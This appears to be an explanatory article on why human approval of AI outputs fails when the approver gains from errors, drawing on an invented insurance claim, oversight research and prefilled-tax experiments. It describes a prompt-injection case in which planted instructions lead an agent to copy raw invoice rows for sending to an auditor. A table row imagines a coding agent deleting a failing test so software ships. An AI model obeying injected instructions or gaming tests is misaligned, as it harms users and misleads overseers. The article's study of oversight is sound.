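# Human approval of AI output when the approver gains from its errors

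## What approving an AI's output involves

An AI system with an approval step holds back an output until a person, called the approver, agrees to it. The output may be a document, a decision or an action such as sending a file or moving money. The approver is often the user who asked for the output.

How well human approval catches errors depends on whether the approver prefers a correct output to a flawed one. That preference weakens or reverses when a flaw benefits the approver and harms someone else, as with an insurance claim that is too high or a convenient answer that a third party will rely on. An interested approver gains if a flawed output goes through, while a disinterested reviewer neither gains nor loses from the decision.

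### From draft to effect

The user gives the AI a task, and the AI produces a draft or proposes an action. The software shows the user some account of it, and the user approves, rejects or edits it. If the user approves, the software sends the document, runs the command or makes the payment, and the output then affects people who never saw what the user was shown.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working approval system for scientists who run large computations with the help of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. Before an agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a computation, it can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. This request for approval of a single action is called a permission prompt. The platform has three settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes, and the user applies them. At "approve",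 the default, the agent works freely inside the user's own project but asks before taking riskier steps. At "autopilot", it never asks. The agent can read logs and documentation without approval at any setting.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It describes approving each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and as impossible for every action of an agent on a long task. Designers therefore reserve approval prompts for the actions that matter.

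Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call pausing for approval the simplest and most common safeguard for agents. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) finds that human review or approval before anyone acts on an output is also the most commonly proposed safety measure for AI in high-stakes public work such as policing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why approval is practical for developers. An agent works without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do, and somebody has to judge its actions as they happen. The user is already there and knows what the task was for. Lawmakers like having an approver for a different reason, which is that a human in the loop is an identifiable person and therefore tempting to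 regulate, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop*.

### A claim for $9,000

Suppose a pipe bursts and ruins part of a house's contents. The owner asks an AI assistant to draft her home insurance claim from her photographs, receipts and notes. That evidence supports a claim of $6,000, but the draft comes to $9,000 because the AI has priced several old items as if they were new and expensive. The software shows her the list of items and the total and asks her to approve. If she does, the claim goes to the insurer.

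The extra $3,000 is a favourable error, one that benefits the approver. If the AI had instead left out a $3,000 item, the draft would come to $3,000 while the evidence still supported $6,000. That would be an unfavourable error, one that leaves the approver worse off. The two errors are the same size, and she would check for both on the same screen with the same receipts. But she has good reason to look for the missing item, whereas correcting the inflated total means giving up $3,000 that the insurer might otherwise pay.

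The example is invented, but similar software exists. Claims Journal (2026) interviewed April Stone, the senior director of claims at the American home insurer Openly, about a tool that turns customers' handwritten lists and photographs into inventories of damaged contents and prices each item. Openly's own adjusters verify the result, whereas in the example only the claimant checks the draft before it goes out.

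### Detecting, authorising, taking responsibility

Approving an AI's output can serve several functions, and an approver may be fit for one but useless for another. *AgenticOS* (2026), which proposes a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, gives the request for human approval three functions: interrupting a high-risk action, letting the user confirm that the action matches what they want, and permanently recording who confirmed what. Crootof and her co-authors list nine roles that a human in the loop may fill, including slowing a system down and preserving jobs. Three functions matter for the claimant's approval.

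Most people who ask for a human check want it to detect errors. Its success is measured by the detection rate, the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer or check catches. Crootof and colleagues recount how Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations the system made on its own were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those where a human reviewer took part. The two figures come from different groups of cases, so the gap between them does not reliably measure the reviewers' effect, but it suggests that people can catch many errors and still let many through.

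Authorising an action is a different kind of approval. Only the claimant can decide whether to make a claim. Her stake in the outcome is not a defect here, because it is why the decision belongs to her. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) want designers to separate suggestion from permission for the related reason that a model may draft and propose, but the authority to act has to come from outside it.

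Approval can also assign responsibility. American flood insurance offers an example that doesn't involve AI. According to FEMA's training page *Section VII. General Conditions*, the policyholder must submit a "proof of loss", a signed and sworn statement of the amount claimed, within 60 days. But the policyholder need not have written it. According to the State of Hawaii's *NFIP Flood Claim Process* (2018), the adjuster assesses the damage, then supplies both the estimate and the form for signature. The policyholder therefore answers for contents that someone else prepared, which is reasonable if the signer can judge the figures. Crootof and her co-authors borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who has no real power over the result and whose role is to take the blame.

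When the claimant approves the $9,000 draft, she authorises the submission and puts her name to it. She has either found no errors or not acted on any she found. A designer who counts her click as error-checking confuses authorising a claim with checking it. This mistake is common. Crootof and her co-authors complain that even policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely state what they want that human to do.

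### Four conditions, and the one the claimant may fail

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails this test.
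- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role requires, which here means reducing risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others.

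The claimant meets most of these conditions. She can edit the total or refuse to send it. She knows what she owned, how old it was and roughly what she paid, probably better than anyone at the insurer will. Nobody is rushing her. But she is using the software to get paid, and Sterz and colleagues list conflicting interests as one reason a person may lack fitting intentions. A scrupulous claimant would still correct an inflated total, and so would meet all four conditions. Nothing in the approval step, though, makes her scrupulous or shows the insurer whether she was.

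They hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A claimant who knowingly sends the inflated claim is therefore fully responsible for it but ineffective as a check on it. Her approval can be excellent grounds for blaming her later without giving anyone who relies on her signature evidence that the figure is right.

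The claimant was arguably never an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Nobody did that for the claimant, so on this definition her click is not oversight, and a system that depends on it should be described as having none. But the same framework allows one person to be both user and overseer, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects its mistakes. The two roles are mostly compatible for the radiologist, since a wrong diagnosis is bad for the patient and does the radiologist no good, but they conflict for the claimant, who can gain from the errors she would have to correct.

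People who use AI agents now routinely oversee them too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi focus on this double role, in which users pursue their own goals through an agent while also granting it permissions, judging its accuracy and trying to foresee harm. They worry mainly about attention and skill. People who approve prompt after prompt stop reading them, and people who leave a task to an agent lose the expertise they would need to judge its work, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Most of their remedies address these problems through breaks, rotations, training and better-timed prompts. Such measures can make users better judges of an agent's output, but they don't remove a user's interest in approving an error that benefits them. The paper addresses motive only briefly, recommending that the person who oversees should not also benefit from approval. Industry professionals interviewed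 for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) also complained that the people companies put in charge of oversight may have incentives to place business interests first.

### Three causes of a bad approval

An approver may let a flawed output through because they could not see the error, did not look for it, or saw it and accepted it.

Sometimes the approver can't see the error on the screen. Hossain and his co-authors describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. During the task, the agent reads a document containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so to spot the breach, the user would have to know how the agent built the file several steps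 earlier.

The same researchers measured how much the display matters by asking 80 volunteers to play the reviewer and decide on 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
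| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them had an uncertain further effect, with an adjusted estimate of a 7.9-percentage-point reduction in unsafe approvals and a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. As the last row shows, people who had all the information they needed still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers to judge invented scenarios.

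Some of those failures may belong to the second cause. Approvers stop checking output for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Habituation means paying less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Rubber-stamping is approving as a formality, without a review that could change the outcome. People can do all of these without being stupid or acting in bad faith. Sterz and her co-authors point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to something else, so nobody is watching when a rare error occurs.

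The third cause is different in kind. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people pick out a signal from noise, gives a way to express the difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to separate a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the reviewer demands before acting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the model to people who check AI-assisted work, and gives the threshold of evidence at which objecting serves the checker best:

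β* = [Pr(true) / Pr(error)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

The first fraction compares how common true statements and errors are. In the second, V_CR is the value of leaving a true statement alone, C_FA the cost of wrongly changing one, V_H the value of catching an error and C_M the cost of missing one. The checker's motive affects the denominator, V_H + C_M, which is what she gains by catching an error instead of missing it. For the claimant with the missing item, that sum is $3,000. With the inflated total, it is minus $3,000, and she has no reason to object however strong the evidence, at least if she cares only about money and the audit probability, the chance that someone else later examines the accepted claim, is zero. Her sensitivity may already be high, and a clearer screen of the kind Hossain and his co-authors tested would only help her notice the $3,000 error sooner.

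The software's log records the same approval in all three cases. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly point out that a high approval rate may mean that the model is good or that the review is ceremonial. Finding out more requires information from outside the log. A tester can plant known errors in the review stream to measure whether reviewers catch them, or a second person can independently check a sample of a reviewer's decisions (a back-check). Even then, the causes can overlap. For example, a claimant may glance at the total and read no further because she likes it.

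## Working out who gains from an error and when checking pays

To find a conflict of interest in an approval step, a designer should first list the kinds of error an output could contain. For each one, the designer should write down who gains if it goes through, who loses, who could notice it at the moment of approval, and whom the software asks to approve. Each kind of error needs its own entry because the same approver, such as the claimant with the burst pipe, may be a good check on one kind and a poor check on another.

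The table does this for the insurance claim, for a coding agent (an AI that writes and runs software) and for a researcher who has an AI analyse her data.

| Output | Possible error | Who gains | Who loses | Who can see it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | AI prices old items as new | Claimant | Insurer | Claimant | Claimant |
| Insurance claim | AI leaves out a damaged item | Insurer | Claimant | Claimant | Claimant |
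| Coding agent's action | Agent deletes a failing test so that the software ships on time | Developer | People who use the software | Developer, if she opens the change | Developer |
| Coding agent's action | Agent overwrites the developer's own work | Nobody | Developer | Developer, if the prompt names the file | Developer |
| Statistical analysis | AI drops inconvenient data points without good reason | Researcher | Readers who rely on the result | Researcher, and anyone with the data and code | Researcher |
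| Statistical analysis | AI makes a slip that hides a real effect | Nobody | Researcher and readers | Researcher, and anyone with the data and code | Researcher |
| Statistical analysis | AI uses an outdated copy of the data | Unclear until someone reruns it | Unclear | Researcher, if she checks the file | Researcher |

A row is a warning if the approver also appears under "who gains". The warning is more serious if the people who lose can't see the error, as when an insurer receives a list of prices but not the age of the sofa. The gain doesn't have to be money. It can be a free evening for the developer or a publishable result for the researcher. A co-author's signature would not remove the researcher's conflict of interest, because the co-author wants the same publication.

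### Putting amounts on the claimant's choice

How much a conflict of interest matters depends on the sums involved. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers, and it treats the approver as someone who adds up costs and benefits.

- B is what she gains if the flaw goes through: $3,000.
- q is the audit probability: 5 percent.
- L is what she loses if an audit finds the flaw, repayment included: $10,000.
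- m is the cost to her conscience of sending a claim she knows to be wrong: $1,000.
- p is the chance that the draft contains the flaw: 10 percent.
- d is the chance that a check finds the flaw if it is there: 0.8.
- c is the cost of checking, in time and trouble: $20.

Suppose first that she has noticed the inflated total. Leaving it in brings her B, at an expected cost of qL + m. She corrects it if

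qL + m > B.

The left side comes to $500 + $1,000 = $1,500, which is less than $3,000, so she sends the claim as it is.

Now suppose that she has noticed nothing and is deciding whether to go through the receipts. An overstatement she doesn't know about is worth B − qL to her, with no deduction for conscience, because m arises only once she knows. If she found it and corrected it, her position would change by qL − B. A check turns up an overstatement with probability p·d, so looking pays only if

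p·d·(qL − B) > c.

Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × ($500 − $3,000), or minus $200, so she would not check even if checking were free. If she checked and found the error, she would leave it in and feel bad about it, so checking would cost her $80 in expected guilt and $20 in effort.

Finding a missing $3,000 item gains her that amount. With the same chances and cost, looking is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $3,000 = $240 for $20 of effort, so she looks. Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Tax Reporting Behavior*, derive a similar asymmetry for taxpayers whose forms the authorities have partly filled in, as long as expected penalties are low.

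If a clearer screen raised d from 0.8 to 1, the value of looking for the overstatement would fall from minus $200 to minus $250, because she would be more likely to find something she would rather not know. In the model, she pays L whether or not she knew about the flaw. If the insurer penalises only knowing misstatements, staying ignorant also spares her L, so no audit probability gives her a reason to look.

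### Wilful ignorance

The conscience term m appears in the condition for correcting an error but not in the condition for looking, so there are some errors the claimant would correct if she saw them but prefers not to see. If she noticed an overstatement of $1,200, she would correct it, since $1,500 is more than $1,200. But looking for it is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × ($500 − $1,200), or −$56, so she doesn't look. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) defines this behaviour as "the deliberate avoidance of morally relevant information". With m at $4,000, she would correct even the $3,000 error if she saw it, but she would still have no reason to look for it.

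Dana, Weber and Kuang designed the standard experiment on this behaviour in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), and *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports its numbers. Each participant chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the baseline version, taking $6 left an anonymous stranger with $1, while taking $5 gave the stranger $5. Seventy-four percent took the $5. In a second version, there was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were swapped, which would make taking $6 better for both. Participants could click a button to find out, at no cost. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25 percent took the $6. Because participants chose whether to click, the generosity of those who did can't be attributed entirely to what they learned.

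Dana and his co-authors conclude that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions another explanation, that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. Under either explanation, a person who would correct a known error may let through one they haven't checked for.

The same experiment also counts against the model. There was no audit, looking was free, and a click had an even chance of revealing a reason to give up a dollar. On the model's assumptions, clicking would lose a participant 50 cents on average, so nobody should have clicked. More than half did, so the model fits only a large minority of participants.

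Later work confirms that the minority is large. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind version. The meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and finds that 40 percent avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when the experimenters provided the information. But Grossman and Hua found rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 percent across 14 of the published articles. They also report null results in Norwegian samples and in some donation settings, and they suspect that inattention explains a sizable part of the behaviour. The 40 percent figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for insurance claims.

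The layout of a choice makes a large difference to how many people stay uninformed about its consequences. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Grossman varied what participants had to do to stay uninformed. When they had to click to learn the consequences, 45 percent stayed ignorant. The share was 25 percent when they had to click either way, and 3 percent when they had to click to remain ignorant. An approval screen that puts the item list behind a "details" link resembles the 45 percent condition. Opening the list by default takes little work and is probably worth doing, but the comparison is imperfect, because Grossman's participants had only one fact to learn, while a claimant can have the whole list in front of her and still not compare it with her receipts.

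One experiment tests the same behaviour with an AI system. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, had participants decide how a private lender would allocate real $10,000 loans, using an AI's predictions of default risk. Chan randomly assigned some participants to payoffs that depended on repayment, while the others had no stake in it. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports that people who saw explanations revealing that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. People whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial or when demographic details were hidden, which suggests that people were avoiding the moral content rather than the effort of reading. But some of the low demand was a mistake,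 since participants in a secondary experiment undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

### How little an approval proves

An insurer that receives an approved claim wants to know how likely the claim is to be wrong. Suppose 10 percent of draft claims are flawed, and an approver passes 95 percent of the flawed drafts and 99 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, she approves 95 flawed and 891 sound, so the chance that an approved draft is flawed is 95/986, or 9.6 percent. The chance was 10 percent before her review, so the insurer learns almost nothing from her approval.

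Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are flawed. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the flawed drafts and passes 99 percent of the sound ones approves 40 flawed drafts and 891 sound ones. The chance of a flaw in an approved draft falls from 10 percent to 40/931, or 4.3 percent, which is a real improvement but far from a guarantee. The improvement depends on the gap between the pass rates for flawed and sound drafts. Overall, these two people approve 98.6 and 93.1 percent of drafts, and an insurer who saw only those rates could easily take both for rubber stamps.

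*Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026) models an analyst whose report is later reviewed. A report that survives review reflects well on the analyst, but a mistaken report can also survive if the reviewers fail to repair it, and on the record it looks as good as a correct one. Survival becomes evidence of sound work once reviewers are more likely to repair a mistake than to miss it. That is true of the reviewer who catches 60 percent of flaws but not of the approver who catches 5 percent.

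An interested approver also creates a problem that the overall error rate conceals. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 drafts overstate the claim by $3,000 and 50 understate it by $3,000. If nobody checked the drafts, the errors would cancel out and the average claim would be right. Now suppose the claimants behave as the model predicts, and together they fix 40 of the 50 understatements and leave all 50 overstatements alone. The share of flawed claims falls from 10 to 6 percent, so the approval step appears to work, but the average claim is now $120 too high. The 40 claimants who fixed an omission were owed that money and did nothing wrong. Still, an insurer that tracked only the error rate would record an improvement, even though the remaining errors now cost it money on average.

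### Formal models of review effort

Several recent models describe how hard a person will check an AI's work. Most concern reviewers who care too little about errors, a milder problem than the claimant's.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, in which the chance of having found an existing error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. A worker who wants to minimise total time, including time spent later on errors that got through, should check only if the AI's error rate exceeds

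κ / (cost of an escaped error − cost of repairing it now).

If κ is 5 minutes, an escaped error wastes 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. As long as the AI's error rate is above that, a worker who judges the rate correctly lets errors through at 0.85 percent. A better AI therefore reduces checking, but it doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold and the worker stops checking.

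Lijo notes that someone other than the reviewer often bears the consequences of an escaped error. Under the formula, if she loses only 60 of the 600 minutes herself, her threshold rises from 0.85 percent to 10 percent. If she loses less than the 10 minutes a repair would take, no error rate makes checking worth her while.

Workload has a similar effect. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose members review AI drafts while other tasks wait. A reviewer should examine a draft only if its apparent risk of error, multiplied by the effectiveness of her review and the loss from an escaped error, exceeds the value of her attention. A longer queue makes her attention more valuable, so a draft must look riskier to justify review. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold for examining a draft rises from 10.6 to 32.9 percent.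 Reviewers can therefore let more errors through when risky drafts are more common, even if they are neither biased nor lazy.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give the worker and the institution separate payoffs and let the worker choose whether to do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In their model, a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change which option they choose. Better AI can also leave the institution worse off by tempting people who are poor at checking to delegate work they used to do well. The researchers fit the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7 percent of cases. With the AI's help, the figure was 39.5 percent, in about a third less time. The difference is only two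 cases, so the example shows how to use the model but is not evidence that the model is true.

Lijo ran a test on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, it checked nearly everything or nearly nothing, and it switched close to the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

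An employer could try to fix this by paying reviewers for correct results, but Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this gets ever more expensive as the AI improves. When errors are rare, a reviewer who accepts everything is nearly always right and collects nearly all the pay. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to keep a risk-neutral reviewer working grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Better formulas based on accuracy slow this growth but cannot stop it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work on the same problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which implies that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

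The claimant's own incentive to check also shrinks as errors become rarer. Looking for a missing $3,000 item costs her $20 and is worth $240 when 10 percent of drafts omit one. When fewer than about 0.8 percent do, looking is worth less than it costs, so she stops checking even for errors that hurt her.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for effort then depends on the bonus and on how many errors the employer plants, even if the AI rarely errs by itself. The paper's proof assumes rational reviewers who know the rules, and its experiments simulate reviewers' effort, so how well people would respond is still unknown.

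In all four models, the reviewer never profits from a mistake. She loses time when an error escapes or earns money when the result is correct, but this incentive is too weak. By contrast, an undetected overstatement is worth $2,500 to the claimant after allowing for the risk of an audit.

### What the illustration leaves out

Some people treat honesty as a fixed rule. They would correct an overstatement whether it was $3,000 or $30,000, and they would check the receipts because they consider that part of signing a claim. No value of m captures this, because conscience enters the model only after the error has been found. The participants who clicked the button in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment may have included many such people, along with others who were just curious. A designer can reasonably expect some real approvers to follow the same rule.

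The model also covers only a single transaction. A claimant who expects to deal with the same insurer for twenty years has more to lose than one penalty, and so does a researcher whose rivals will try to reproduce her result. One can add these losses to L and the chance of later discovery to q, but both then become guesses. Repeated dealings can also weaken deterrence if an approver learns over the years that nobody checks.

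Finally, the approver may not know in advance whether an error would help or hurt her, as with the outdated copy of the data. Suppose the claimant thinks any flaw is equally likely to be a $3,000 overstatement or a $3,000 omission, and that one pass through the receipts would reveal either. Finding an omission gains her $3,000. Finding an overstatement costs her the equivalent of $1,000 in guilt, because she would leave it in. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × ($1,500 − $500) = $80, well above its $20 cost. So she goes through every receipt, adds the missing item if there is one, and leaves any inflated prices as they are.

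## How people treat a draft that errs in their favour

Prefilled tax returns are the closest well-studied parallel to the claimant's draft. A tax authority fills in a return using what employers, banks and others have reported, and the taxpayer corrects or approves it. Mistakes in the draft can cost or save the taxpayer money. None of the studies below used drafts written by AI, so they show only how people treat a draft that someone else prepared.

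Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Automatic Tax Filing* that the authorities could accurately prefill only 42 to 48 percent of American tax returns from third parties' reports and the taxpayer's previous return, so mistakes in prefilled drafts are a practical concern.

### Seven versions of one tax form

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017) had 554 working adults in the United Kingdom file a return for an invented taxpayer. The taxpayer's profile listed two payments for self-employed work, of 25,200 and 27,100 units of an experimental currency, along with 20,000 in rent and some expenses. Every 1,000 units were worth 50 pence. Participants kept the taxpayer's income minus 40 percent tax on whatever they declared. They knew that the chance of an audit was never above 10 percent. Anyone caught understating paid the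 missing tax plus a fine of half that amount. Participants earned an average of £29.62 for about 22 minutes.

The forms differed in the field for self-employment income. The field was blank on one form and showed the correct total of 52,300 on another. A third form showed 77,500 because the imaginary tax authority had counted one payment twice. The other four showed 25,200 because the authority had missed a payment.

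The too-low figure is a favourable error, because leaving it in saved the participant £5.42 in tax at an expected audit cost of at most 81 pence. Under the claimant's model, only a participant who valued a clear conscience at more than £4.61 would correct it.

In the table, participants count as fully compliant if they got every checkable figure right. The percentages follow from the coefficients of Fonseca and Grimshaw's regression. The correct amount in the last column would be 69,800.

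| Self-employment income on the form | Fully compliant | Average taxable income declared |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | 58,629 |
| Correct | 73% | 61,936 |
| Too high | 39% | 67,711 |
| Too low | 46% | 49,456 |
| Too low, with a checkbox needed for editing | 30% | 44,547 |
| Too low, with a message always on screen | 46% | 52,190 |
| Too low, with the same message only after a low entry | 57% | 55,660 |

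A correct draft raised the share of participants who got the self-employment field right from 75 percent on the blank form to 99 percent, but the difference in full compliance could be due to chance. The too-low draft clearly did harm. On the too-high form, full compliance fell mainly because about 40 percent of participants declared too much, and underpayment was no more common than on the blank form.

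### Inertia and active choice

Twenty-eight participants, about a third of those who received the too-high form, overpaid by leaving the prefilled figure unchanged. This cost each of them around £5 and brought no benefit. On the plain too-low form, 27 participants, also about a third, underpaid by leaving the figure unchanged. People therefore kept an error that cost them money about as often as one that gained them a similar amount, which is hard to explain by greed.

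Fonseca and Grimshaw nevertheless conclude that most underpayment was an active choice. Of the 43 people who underpaid on the plain form with a prefilled figure that was too low, 15 kept that figure and were honest everywhere else. The other 28 either changed it to another wrong figure or kept it and understated their tax elsewhere on the form.

The conclusion holds for the total but probably not for the increase that the faulty draft caused. The group had about 82 members, so the 28 active underpayers made up 34 percent of it, not far above the 28 percent who underpaid on the blank form. The 15 who left the low figure in place added 18 percentage points. These numbers are small, and a person who leaves a favourable figure alone may do so knowingly. In an earlier version of the paper, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015) concede that some participants may not have noticed the error.

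The time people took fits the idea that a draft makes underpaying easier. On the blank form, underpayers took 90 seconds longer on average than honest participants, perhaps because they had to decide what to invent. Underpayers who accepted the too-low figure took 142 seconds on average, about as long as honest participants took on the blank and correct forms.

Psychologists distinguish acts of commission, such as writing down a false figure, from omissions, such as failing to correct one. People tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act. Fonseca and Grimshaw cite an experiment by Nina Mazar and Scott Hawkins in which people deceived more often when the experimenter had already set the false answer and they only had to leave it. An AI draft that inflates the price of an old sofa gives the claimant the same opportunity, because she can leave the false price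 in place instead of typing it herself.

### Evidence from other prefilled returns

Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021), in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, ran two online experiments about income that no third party reports, such as cash tips. When the prefilled return contained no estimate of this income, people complied less than when they filled in the whole return themselves. When it contained an estimate, they complied more. A taxpayer can leave tips off by doing nothing if the draft omits them, but has to delete or lower a figure if the draft includes one.

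The direction of the error mattered more in Bruner and colleagues' experiment than it did among people who kept Fonseca and Grimshaw's prefilled figures. In the experiment, 383 American students filed tax returns over 20 rounds, and prefilled deductions were wrong a quarter of the time. Participants reported 90 percent of the tax they owed on blank forms and 86 percent on correctly prefilled ones. They reported 94 percent when the prefilled deduction was too small, and so cost them money, and 73 percent when it was too large. The fine was three times the unpaid tax, so at two of the three audit rates, honest reporting earned more on average.

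When the form was blank, participants declared 86 percent of the income that the tax authority couldn't see. They declared only 77 percent when other lines were already filled in, even though those figures were correct. Bruner and colleagues speculate that people moved their evasion to the lines they still had to fill in. If they are right, drafting accurate prices for half the items on an insurance claim would not make the claimant's prices for the other half more trustworthy.

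They recommend that a tax authority unsure of a figure should err towards overstating what people owe. This would protect revenue, but some people would overpay, as 28 did on Fonseca and Grimshaw's too-high form. Similarly, an insurer could have an AI leave doubtful items out of claims, and claimants who didn't notice would lose money they were owed.

Evidence from real tax returns comes from Finland, where from 1995 the tax authority sent prefilled returns to some taxpayers but not others, using selection rules that differed between municipalities. In *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance*, Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2016) compared people who received a prefilled return for the first time with similar people elsewhere who did not. The share claiming deductions that the draft left blank fell by 12.6 percentage points, from about 44 percent, and the share reporting income that it left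 blank fell by 1.3 points, from 9.4 percent. When the draft included a deduction for mortgage interest, the share claiming it rose by about 5 points.

Self-interest can't explain the largest of these changes, because failing to claim a deduction costs the taxpayer money. The people who stopped claiming or reporting mostly had small amounts at stake, which suggests they didn't think an amendment was worth the trouble. Total taxable income and tax paid did not change detectably. But the Finnish authorities did not audit the two groups, as Fonseca and Grimshaw point out, so the taxpayers' true income is unknown. The study therefore shows which items people stopped reporting, but not whether their returns became more or less honest.

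### How the form's design changed the result

One of Fonseca and Grimshaw's too-low forms locked the prefilled figure, so participants had to tick a box to edit it and tick again to confirm the new value. Full compliance fell from 46 to 30 percent, and almost half of the participants kept the low figure. Those who filed honestly took 56 seconds longer than honest participants on the plain too-low form. The box was meant to make people think before changing the figure, but it slowed down only those who wanted to correct it. An approval screen with a large "approve" button and an awkward editing menu has the same fault.

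In another version, participants always saw a message that most people in their circumstances entered more than 40,000 and that lower values were more likely to lead to an audit. They had to tick a box to proceed. The share of fully compliant participants did not change, and the rise in declared income was small enough to be due to chance.

The same message worked better when it appeared only after someone entered less than 40,000. Average declared income rose from 49,456 to 55,660, which was no longer clearly different from the average with the blank form. Full compliance was 57 percent instead of 46, but that difference could be due to chance. The message therefore had a clearer effect on how much people understated their income than on how many did so. In the earlier version of the paper, Fonseca and Grimshaw also report that the share of correct entries in the prefilled field rose by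 20 percentage points.

The timing of the message may explain its effect, since it appeared in response to what the participant had just done. The message also combined a statement about other people with a warning about audits, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants could avoid the message by entering 40,000, which still left 12,300 of income unreported.

An insurer could use a similar message when a claimant approves an unusually high price, but it would be harder to choose the price that triggers it. Fonseca and Grimshaw knew the correct income when they set the threshold. An insurer would have to rely on what similar items usually cost, and some claimants do own unusually expensive ones.

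### The "I have checked this" box

Many approval screens ask the user to confirm that the contents are accurate. *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* (Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues, 2020) tested this on tax returns in a laboratory. Participants received a return that was blank, correct, or filled in with too much or too little tax, and some had to confirm that each amount they reported was accurate. Compliance was highest with correct returns, followed by blank ones, those that overstated the tax, and those that understated it. Confirmation raised compliance only when the return overstated the tax.

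A plausible explanation is that the request made people check the figure again. Those who saw that they were about to pay too much had a reason to correct it, while those about to pay too little could still confirm it. Van Dijk and colleagues attribute their overall results to both moral concerns and a tendency to accept the default, so the box may have a different effect in other settings.

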